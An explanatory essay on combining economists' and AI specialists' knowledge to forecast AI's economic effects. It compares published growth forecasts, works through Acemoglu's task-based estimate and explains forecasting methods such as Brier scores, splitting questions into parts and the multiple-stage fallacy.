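# Combining expert knowledge across fields when forecasting transformative technology

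## Why these forecasts need more than one kind of expert

A transformative technology changes how a whole economy works, as the steam engine, electricity and the computer did. Governments, firms and charities want to know in advance what such a technology will do to growth, wages and employment. Forecasting this requires knowledge of what the technology will be able to do, when, and at what cost. It also requires knowledge of how firms adopt new tools, what happens to wages when a machine takes over part of a job, and how governments react. Few people understand both the technology and how society responds to it. Artificial intelligence is currently the most debated case. AI specialists (people who build, measure or study AI systems) and economists both publish forecasts of its economic effects, and each group has to make assumptions about the subject it does not know well.

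In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web essay whose newest references date from 1998, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the people who think hardest about future devices gather around "hard" science fiction, whose authors try to stay realistic. They work out the engineering of starships or virtual reality with some care, but few of them know any social science, so they combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". In his account, economists do understand how societies respond to change, but when they look more than a few years ahead they ignore specific technologies and reason about the economy in the aggregate, which they assume will go on working much as it does now.

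In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), a short book chapter about copying human brains into software, Hanson argued that technologists may foresee a device in detail but then guess at its social consequences with an amateur's intuition, so they have trouble telling which technologies will matter most. Economists, in turn, are amateurs at judging feasibility, and large innovations often strike them as too silly to model. Philosophers call the general habit of judging in one field on the strength of competence in another "epistemic trespassing." Presenting *The Age of Em*, his later book on the same subject, Hanson separated three tasks: extending current trends, working out when a disruptive device will arrive and in what form, and asking what it would change once it was here. Technologists can do the second but are poorly equipped for the third, which Hanson attributes partly to their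 training. As a physics student, he heard that social science was bogus.

In a 1998 paper, Hanson combined the two kinds of knowledge by taking the technologists' premise that computers keep getting cheaper and eventually do most jobs, and putting it into a simple growth model. In the model, machines at first make human workers more productive, and wages rise. Later the machines mostly replace workers, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while economic growth speeds up tenfold or more. An economist would have had no reason to expect anything unusual without the technologists' premise, and an engineer who had only that premise could easily have missed the early rise in wages.

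Hanson offered his diagnosis as an observation, without a survey or count to support it, and his description of economists is now out of date because many of them write specifically about AI. The change is recent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the *New York Times* correspondent Ben Casselman, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" before their message began to shift.

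### Should an economist defer to the engineers?

An obvious remedy is for each group to defer to the other in the other's field. Hanson urged this in 2009 in response to Arnold Kling, a fellow economist who had been claiming that artificial intelligence would be very difficult. In a passage that Kling reprinted on Econlib (2009), Hanson wrote that economists should listen more to "techies" about which technologies are feasible and at what cost, and that techies should listen more to economists about what those costs mean for society.

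Kling rejected this argument. He replied that he tries to avoid arguing from authority even within economics, and that when he cites economic theory, he wants to explain why it is convincing. His doubts about AI came from reading, including the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which he had found a pattern of errors. He also objected that the engineers' claim had no date attached. Someone who says that we will reverse-engineer the human brain "someday" can keep saying it for a thousand years without being wrong. If the engineers named milestones and bet money on the dates, Kling would probably bet against them, despite his lack of credentials.

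In the comments, Hanson asked Kling whether there were any subjects on which he deferred to people who had studied them more, even without understanding their reasons. Kling said there were many, but AI was not one of them because the experts seemed to him ignorant too. He had less confidence in their knowledge than they had, though he did not claim to know more than they did. He preferred a position that would hold up if they turned out to be wrong.

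Other readers saw weaknesses in both sides' arguments. Zac Gochenour pointed out that some arguments take a doctorate to follow, so explanation cannot always replace authority, and a person who has read a few books is badly placed to judge. A commenter called TomB objected to deferring to experts on every subject. He wrote that an expert's conclusion deserves deference only to the extent that it rests on their expertise, so a software expert deserves deference about algorithms but not about what human thought requires. Tom West, who worked in technology, raised the question of which experts to believe. His impression was that most AI researchers regarded brain emulation as a hobby for people who had read too much science fiction.

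TomB's rule seems the best of these, and Hanson came close to it. Readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, quote him as accepting neuroscientists' expertise mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. Nobody has reverse-engineered a human brain, so Kling might well have won his bet. But today's AI systems came from training neural networks, a route that neither man raised in the exchange, so Kling would have learned very little about AI from winning a bet about brains. Choosing the right milestone also takes technical knowledge.

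Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar distinction today between forecasting the technology and forecasting its economic effects. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, he said that his technical projection for 2030 would be whatever answer is most common among researchers inside the AI labs, since he has no grounds to disagree. But he wished some of them would keep quiet about the consequences for labour-force participation. He recalled that, during a visit to one lab, computer scientists asked a group of economists how much AI would add to productivity in the short run. The economists accepted the lab's view of the technology but still answered 1% a year or less through 2030, which surprised their hosts. Bryan also thinks some questions need a third kind of expert. For example, he wants economists to work with people who know drug development to estimate how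 much a better prediction of protein structure speeds it up.

### How far apart the published forecasts are

In October 2025, Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, while most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. After ten years of compounding, an economy would be about 1% larger than it would have been without AI under the lowest forecast, and more than ten times as large under the highest. The range had not narrowed by May 2026, when AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) again put the published forecasts at 0.1% to 30%.

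Cunningham's longer list, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (dated November 2025), covers fourteen studies. Seven that span its range come from Daron Acemoglu of MIT; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the bank Goldman Sachs; the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek; Korinek and Donghyun Suh; and Epoch AI, a research group that built an economic model of AI called GATE.

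| Study | Yearly figure in Cunningham's list | Measure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07% | Total factor productivity | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6% | Total factor productivity | AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5% | Labour productivity | Most firms have already adopted AI |
| BIS (2024) | 2.5% | GDP | Productivity grows 1.5 points a year faster for a decade |
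| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8% | Productivity and output | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18% | Output | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30% | World output | The model's default settings |

The third column matters because Cunningham's list mixes different measures. Labour productivity is output per unit of labour. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is economists' usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. Firms that get better technology also tend to invest more, so the same advance raises labour productivity and GDP by more than it raises TFP. The OECD economists translate their 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. The two largest entries on the list also differ from the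 others because they are total growth rates rather than additions to growth. Korinek and Suh, for example, have growth rising about tenfold to a total of 18%.

Changing the measure multiplies a figure by about one and a half, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0.07% and 18%. But it does make the division between economists and insiders less clear, because the 1.5% at the top of the economists' range and the 3% at the bottom of the insiders' range are not much further apart than two measures of the same forecast can be.

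The low figures are also less independent than their number suggests, because some of the economists' agreement comes from shared methods and assumptions. The European Central Bank and IMF entries for Europe apply Acemoglu's method. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, whose figure is 0.15%, uses the same estimate as he does of how many tasks firms will find worth automating.

There are exceptions in both camps. Korinek is an economist, but he co-authored two of the largest figures. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, does not personally predict the growth at the top of the insiders' range, an average of 30% a year in the United States over the next decade. He wrote that the model gives that result with some reasonable settings, but that his own timelines are longer.

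Hanson's pattern still appears in the two extreme forecasts. Acemoglu's result depends on an estimate that firms can profitably automate only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI within ten years, which an AI specialist would challenge. The Epoch team assumes a single planner who invests for everyone and whose ideal investment in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion. An economist would challenge that first.

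Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs diverge in the same way. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares two of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, whereas Goldman Sachs expects it to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Cunningham, whom the article also quotes, points out that AI, unlike earlier technologies, has kept improving, which counts against models that treat it as a one-time shock.

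Published forecasts may also exaggerate how much typical members of the two groups disagree. Bryan, who has worked on surveys of both, places Acemoglu at about the 1st percentile of the respondents and Amodei at about the 99th, and says that neither is typical of his profession.

### The joint warning of July 2026

Economists and AI specialists also talk to each other, and some people are now both. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) when the lab released it on 13 July. By 15 July it had close to 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

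In a four-sentence statement, the signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could displace jobs on a large scale and could also greatly raise living standards. They therefore call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, both to understand the economics of such AI and to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer it towards complementing people.

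Who signed the text matters more here than its wording. Its four organisers were all economists, namely Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Cunningham, who works at METR, and Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic. Signatories from the technical side included Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They signed as individuals, and Silicon Canals notes that none of the three companies signed. Acemoglu also signed, so the signatories include economists behind both the 0.07% and the 18% figures.

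They could do so because the text doesn't commit anyone to a number. Every claim in it about the future is qualified with "may" or "could", and Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers keeping it "tight and vague". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked it for this vagueness, objecting that policymakers are to act before they have any idea what they are doing, on the basis that AI might have big effects and could have risks. Acemoglu's public remarks show how much the wording leaves open. Transformer reports that in late 2024 he estimated that AI would take over or heavily aid about 5% of jobs within a decade. The week of the statement, he told Guggenheim (2026), in the newsletter *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. The two figures measure different things, so nobody can tell from them whether he has changed his mind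 about the technology, the economy, or neither.

The statement is good evidence that the two professions share a worry and increasingly have colleagues in common. But no outcome could prove it wrong as a forecast, which is the fault Kling complained of in 2009.

### Forecasts that someone can check

A *probability forecast* assigns a probability to an event defined clearly enough that everyone can later agree whether it happened. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, one participant gives a 65% chance that growth will become "explosive", meaning far above the past century's average for at least a decade, once AI automates the vast majority of tasks people now perform. His opponent gives 10% to 20%. Settling which of them judges better would take a long run of forecasts rather than a single outcome, because an event with a 20% chance does sometimes happen.

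We can check such a run for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

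The *Brier score* catches the difference. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% every morning scores 0.21. An equally well-calibrated colleague who says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the others scores about 0.11.

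A *superforecaster* is someone whom organisers have selected for this kind of accuracy, whatever their field, so an accountant with no training in computer science could qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys on the future of AI, uses the term in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) for people who, for example, finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a tournament on existential risks, points out that superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to AI or to the distant future.

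A *conditional forecast* assumes that a particular scenario comes true. For example, Korinek and Suh's 18% is a forecast of growth if machines could do all human work within twenty years. Someone can accept that figure and still expect fairly ordinary growth because she thinks the scenario is unlikely. The probability she gives the scenario is a *scenario probability*. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, gave 14% to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. An *unconditional forecast* weights all the scenarios by their probabilities. Much of the confusion in comparisons like Cunningham's comes from comparing conditional forecasts with unconditional ones.

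There are two ways to combine several people's answers. *Pooling* merges answers to the same question. The two debaters in Asterisk both gave a probability of explosive growth, so one could average 65% and, say, 15% to get 40%. *Joining* merges answers to different parts of a question. Suppose an AI specialist gives a 20% chance that machines will do most office work by 2035, and an economist expects growth of 5% a year if they do and 2% if they do not. The joined forecast is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2%, or 2.6% a year. Averaging the specialist's 20% with the economist's 5% would be meaningless, and even the correct calculation fails if the two understand "most office work" differently.

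## Splitting the question into parts that belong to different fields

An economist and an AI specialist can join their answers only if someone has first divided the question between them. That job usually falls to the person who wants the forecast, who may be an expert in neither field. It takes five steps:

1. Write the outcome down precisely enough that two people could later agree on its value.
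2. List the quantities it depends on.
3. Beside each quantity, name the field whose evidence bears on it.
4. Mark the quantities that no single field can supply.
5. Wherever one field's answer is another's starting point, define that variable so that both read it the same way.

### How much will AI add to US growth?

Nobody can answer the question in that form, because it doesn't specify what is growing, over what period, or compared with what. Such loose wording causes mistakes. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's figure of 0.71% with Korinek's 18% and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is an annual rate, so the yearly gap between Acemoglu's TFP figure and Korinek's GDP figure is about 250-fold.

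The word "add" is also awkward because it implies a comparison with an economy without AI, which nobody will observe. A forecaster who wants a checkable answer may prefer to ask about total growth, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for 2030 and 2050. A budget office that needs AI's own contribution has to accept that economists will still disagree about it after the period ends. That office could ask, "By how many percentage points a year, on average, will AI raise US TFP growth from 2026 to 2035, compared with the same economy without AI?"

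The answer depends on at least five quantities.

| Quantity | What someone has to estimate | Whose evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which tasks AI can do, and when | AI specialists |
| Cost and reliability | What it costs to have AI do a task as dependably as a person | AI specialists, plus engineers and managers in each industry |
| Adoption | How many firms use AI for those tasks, and how quickly | Economists and historians of technology |
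| Substitution between tasks | Whether spending and workers move towards the tasks AI makes cheap or towards the rest | Economists |
| Policy response | What regulators, courts and licensing boards allow | Lawyers, political scientists and economists |

The Forecasting Research Institute divides the question more coarsely, into capability, economic effects and policy. It assigns capability to the computer scientists who build benchmarks and to researchers who collect forecasts of AI progress, and economic effects to economists. Policy comes last because the best policy depends on the answers to the other two.

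The cost and reliability row doesn't belong to any single field. Whether AI can do a hospital's billing more cheaply than a clerk depends on the price of running the model, which an AI specialist can project. It also depends on the clerk's wage, and on how often a wrong code slips through and what that costs, which people learn by trying the model in a billing department. This is a *hybrid question*, one that takes evidence and skills from more than one field to answer well. Policy response is also a hybrid question. AI Frontiers gives the example of software that reads medical images, which has to get past device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state credentialing boards. The organiser should mark such questions as hybrid instead of giving them to the specialist in the closest field, who will probably answer even without the other expertise needed.

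The variable that passes from the AI specialists to the economists needs the most care. The Forecasting Research Institute told its respondents that its descriptions of future AI were about capability, not adoption. It counted a capability as achieved only once an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This makes cost and reliability part of the AI specialists' question and leaves adoption to the economists. But under this definition, a system that does a clerk's job at a tenth of the cost with somewhat more errors doesn't count as having the capability, even though plenty of firms would buy it.

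Surveys of AI researchers can give inconsistent dates when the variable is less clear. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, recommend separating capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They attribute the later date partly to deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, which are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. An economist who asked these researchers when machines could do everyone's job could have received answers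 69 years apart, depending on the wording.

One way to test whether part of a question is well defined is to give it to someone who does not know what it is for. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI forecaster to split a question into one to five subquestions for "colleagues" who never see the main question. Each subquestion therefore needs its own background and exact resolution criteria. The same rule would suit human experts. If an AI specialist has to ask why the economist wants the number, the definition is not finished. A specialist who doesn't know the purpose also has less opportunity to bias the answer towards a favoured conclusion.

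### Acemoglu's estimate, input by input

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07% a year, the lowest in Cunningham's list, is a split of this kind carried out by one person. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. So:

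TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He builds each of these from two further numbers. About 19.9% of the work in the US economy, by value, consists of tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up considerably. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of such a task, and labour makes up 53.5% of its total cost, which gives a saving of 14.4%. The whole calculation is:

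0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Three of the four inputs are about AI. The exposure figure uses ratings published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. They rated which tasks people could finish in half the time with help from language models or software built on them. The 27% is an average from two experiments, also published in 2023. In one, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster. In the other, customer-support agents with an AI assistant became about 14% more productive.

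The 23% is the weakest of the three. It comes from a January 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, the software that recognises what is in an image. They estimated how much visual work a firm would save money by automating, given the cost of building and installing a vision system. But most of the tasks in Eloundou's ratings involve text. Millions of customers share one language model, so a firm may not need to pay for a custom system, and the true share could be much higher than 23%. It could also be lower if checking the model's output uses up the savings.

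The formula only multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table raises the share of exposed tasks worth automating from 23% to 50%, an arbitrary figure, and the cost saving from 14.4% to the 30% that the OECD economists assume.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
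| Larger saving | 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Both changes | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |

With both changes the gain is 0.3 points a year, which falls within the OECD's range. Other economists have made larger changes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from Eloundou's ratings and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on their assumptions about adoption and profitability. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and projects an economy 1.5% larger by 2035.

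No reasonable inputs to the formula produce the growth that AI insiders forecast. If AI affected every task in the economy and saved 30% on each, the formula would give a gain of about 30% over ten years, or 3 points a year, which is only the bottom of the insiders' range. That figure is rough because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. The insiders must therefore expect growth from something the formula leaves out.

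Acemoglu's estimate appears in several versions. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71%, and small changes to the inputs later lowered this to 0.66%. He regards even that as an upper bound. The experiments measured easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient, where success depends on context and has no objective measure. Allowing for hard tasks lowered the estimate to less than 0.55% in the draft and less than 0.53% in the final version.

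### What Acemoglu and his critics have said since

Acemoglu has kept his forecast while openly acknowledging its uncertainty. In July 2025 he called his numbers "just guesses" but said that the basis for them remained, according to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025). In May 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that his view had not changed much, according to Digital Today, though he said AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, were worth watching. His estimate was still 0.55% over a decade in June, when Lichtenberg interviewed him for *Fortune* in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). According to DonanımHaber's Turkish account of that interview, *Yapay zeka abartılıyor mu?*, he explained that automation adds much to productivity only when the machine is far cheaper than a person or clearly better. The cost of fitting the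 machine into the business can cancel out a small advantage.

He restated the estimate in an essay for *The Humanist Review*, a Microsoft AI magazine first published in July 2026 (Rediff, *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'*). According to Inc. Russia, he reasons that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of US work. He expects firms to automate about a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all US work, making GDP about 1.5% higher. He calls the 5% "no more than a guesstimate" (Business Today, *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*).

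The quarter is almost the same as the 23% Acemoglu used in 2024, but he now bases it on how slowly electricity and computers spread instead of the cost of installing computer vision. Only half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations. The two kinds of evidence may happen to agree, but since the estimate barely changed when he replaced the evidence, it is fair to wonder how much it depended on the evidence.

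He also concedes that AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. This faster improvement should raise the share of exposed tasks unless he had already allowed for it, and he did assume some progress through the late 2020s. He replies that there are still few applications that firms can easily install and that change how they produce things. This is a reasonable point about adoption, where an economist's judgment should count for most, but it doesn't show that the 20% figure is still right.

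Critics have mostly attacked the list of quantities rather than the arithmetic. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. It argues that the main omission is research, and that if AI let scientists in more fields make discoveries by spending money on computing, that alone could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula excludes such gains because it counts only savings on tasks that people already do. This is a strong objection to treating 0.66% as a forecast of everything AI will do by 2034, but a weaker one to treating it as an estimate of what firms will save on today's tasks.

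AI Frontiers describes a different dispute, over whether hard tasks are a separate category. Korinek thinks difficulty is a matter of degree, so he expects models to progress from transcribing audio to diagnosing patients. The article proposes a test using wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers keep theirs, Acemoglu is right about which tasks AI can take over. Korinek is right if wage gaps between occupations shrink as AI spreads, and do so faster than retraining could explain. As of May 2026, the article found no sign that the gaps were shrinking.

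Productivity statistics are a poorer test. Acemoglu thinks AI has not shown up in them yet. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an economist's running review of the research, took the same view at first but reported in March 2026 that newly revised data were showing signs of gains from AI. A single revision cannot settle the matter. An effect of 0.07 points a year is also too small to pick out from the ordinary ups and downs of national productivity, so the statistics could hardly prove Acemoglu right, though they could prove him wrong.

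### Does splitting a question make the answer better?

Textbooks on decision-making had long recommended splitting hard questions into parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon looked for evidence that this worked, found very little, and tested it on 151 students at the Wharton business school. Half the students in each class answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. For that question, the other half estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used, and the share of film that was in colour. The experimenters then calculated the answer from these estimates.

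They scored each answer with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. The split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. When the question was how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting helped most where the students knew least, but their answers could still be far off. When the question was how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren sent in for a radio contest, the median error ratio in one group was 351 for direct answers and 185 for split ones.

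Later work found that splitting a question can also make estimates worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that splitting helps only with very large, uncertain numbers, and tested this by giving ten problems to 280 people. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities. For the number of car accidents in a year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities. One of these was the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year, whose parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People who guessed it directly were wrong by a factor of about 5, and people who estimated the parts were wrong by a factor of about 47.

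MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the typical gain on the large quantities when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. They got the 20 by subtracting one error ratio from the other. In their table, the median error ratio falls from about 27 to about 8, so the estimates became about three times as accurate.

They name three conditions for success. The whole should be hard to estimate, people should be able to estimate the parts with smaller relative errors, and the errors in the parts should not all be in the same direction. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the advice to split only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

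AI's effect on growth is hard to estimate, since the published figures differ by a factor of several hundred. US growth next quarter is not hard to estimate, and an economist who built that forecast up from AI capabilities would probably make it worse. It is less clear that splitting the AI question produces easier parts. AI specialists can test which tasks a model completes today, but the share of tasks that firms will find worth automating within ten years may be as hard to guess as the growth effect. The experiments on splitting questions offer only indirect support for splitting this one, because they used almanac questions with known answers and none of the participants was an expert making a forecast.

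Errors in the same direction are the most serious problem. If two inputs are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Someone who underrates AI is likely to underrate it in every input. If Acemoglu's estimates of the exposed share, profitable share and labour saving were each half the true value, the right answer would be eight times his, or 5.3% over ten years. Giving the parts to different people helps, because an AI specialist's mistake about capability may not be in the same direction as an economist's mistake about adoption. It helps less if both have been reading the same papers.

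The parts can also depend on each other even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the exposed share could be 20% or 60%, with equal chances, and so could the share worth automating. Multiplying the two averages gives 40% × 40%, or 16% of all tasks. But if cheap, capable AI raises both shares together, the outcome is either 4% or 36%, which averages 20%, so multiplying everyone's central guess gives a figure that is too low.

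MacGregor's remedy is to split the same question in more than one way and reconcile the answers. A forecaster could count tasks, as Acemoglu did, and then make a second estimate from what electricity and computers added to growth in each decade after their introduction. If the two estimates are far apart, one of them probably omits something.

### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Multiplication is especially error-prone when the parts are probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an Alignment Forum article, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination,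 while Silver's figures implied 25%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can make almost anything look improbable. People hesitate to give probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate. If six stages each have a 90% chance, the chance of passing all six is 53%, but a forecaster who cautiously says 75% for each will arrive at 18%. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this method.

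That goes too far, because the multiplication is correct if every probability is conditional on the stages before it. Yudkowsky makes this condition his first point, in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). A forecaster who considers a late stage has to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones have happened, and ask what else would probably be true there. Kaufman had himself estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had picked out that estimate as a worse example of the fallacy than Silver's forecast. In a reply that appears in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional, but that he had not made this clear enough.

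The difference is large for AI. Suppose a forecast comes true only if, by 2035, AI is capable of most office work, cheap enough to compete with people, popular with firms, and acceptable to regulators. Someone who judges each condition from today's world and gives it 50% gets a 6% chance of all four. But in a world where AI can already do most office work, its developers would have had strong reasons to lower the price, and firms would have had strong reasons to try it. The same person might then give the conditions 50%, 80%, 70% and 80%, which makes the chance of all four 22%.

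Acemoglu multiplies shares of tasks rather than probabilities, but his 23% has the same problem. He needed the share of tasks worth automating among those exposed to language models, but he had only the share among visual tasks.

A chain of stages describes only one route to the outcome. Forecasters can correct this by adding other routes, such as growth through faster research, but that can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, warns that a long enough list of alternatives can make an unlikely event look likely. If six independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. But if all six depend on the same breakthrough in AI, the chance could be close to 10%.

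## Recognising a specialist who is speaking outside their field

An organiser who has listed the field each part of the question belongs to can compare that list with each expert's own field. An AI specialist is answering within his field when he predicts when machines will be able to handle customer complaints, but not when he goes on to predict how many people will lose their jobs. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named this practice in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) and argued that people who do it should usually be far less confident in their answers.

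The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

### Why shared questions make trespassing common

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. Experts in a field have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and the skill to interpret it well. They can still be wrong, as Newton often was. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both.

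Specialists speaking outside their field may not know the evidence, or may not be able to judge it, and what would help depends on which is missing. An AI engineer who is good at statistics may never have read a study of how quickly factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, but could follow one, and so could catch up by reading. An economist may know every published test score of a new model but be unable to tell whether the test questions had leaked into its training data, and probably needs a colleague who can.

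Pauling's trespass was easy to see because he was a chemist giving medical advice. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is more common on hybrid questions, which draw on several fields, because hardly anyone is an expert in all of them. People can become trespassers without changing what they do. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists produced relevant findings, and philosophers who kept to the old methods were leaving out some of the evidence. Economists who forecast long-run growth are in a similar position. In 2005 they could reasonably extend the productivity trend without knowing anything about machine learning, but anyone forecasting growth for 2035 is making an assumption about AI, even if they never mention it.

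Ballantyne objects to people giving confident answers to questions outside their field, though not to their investigating those questions. Suppose an economist accepts an answer to a hybrid question while knowing that she lacks relevant evidence or skills from another field. Ballantyne argues that she therefore knows she formed her view without something a reliable view requires, and that she should lower her confidence unless she has good reason to think the gap is harmless. Her answer may still be true, but she reached it in an unreliable way.

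Once the economist recognises the question as hybrid, she has reason to doubt that her own field's test is enough. This puts her in a worse position than the mechanic Ballantyne compares her to, who has run one reliable five-minute test on an engine and can ignore a slower test without knowing what it would have shown. Ballantyne leaves open how far her confidence should fall, which is what someone using her forecast would most like to know.

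### Three defences and their weaknesses

A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing useful to add. This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, who have skills that most people lack but no reliable method. However, it takes some knowledge of a field to see that it is worthless, and outsiders are quick to assume it. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his specialism is a complete waste of time. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, describes a survey by Dunning's psychology laboratory in which the people who dismissed scientists' conclusions on subjects such as vaccines and climate change mostly knew little about scientific method and tended to believe that scientists can say whatever they like. The people who told Hanson, when he was a physics student, that social science was bogus may have known equally little about what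 stops economists from saying whatever they like.

A trespasser can also defend herself by claiming that her own field has already settled the matter. She then has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it. Ballantyne thinks conclusive evidence is rare on the hybrid questions that people find interesting.

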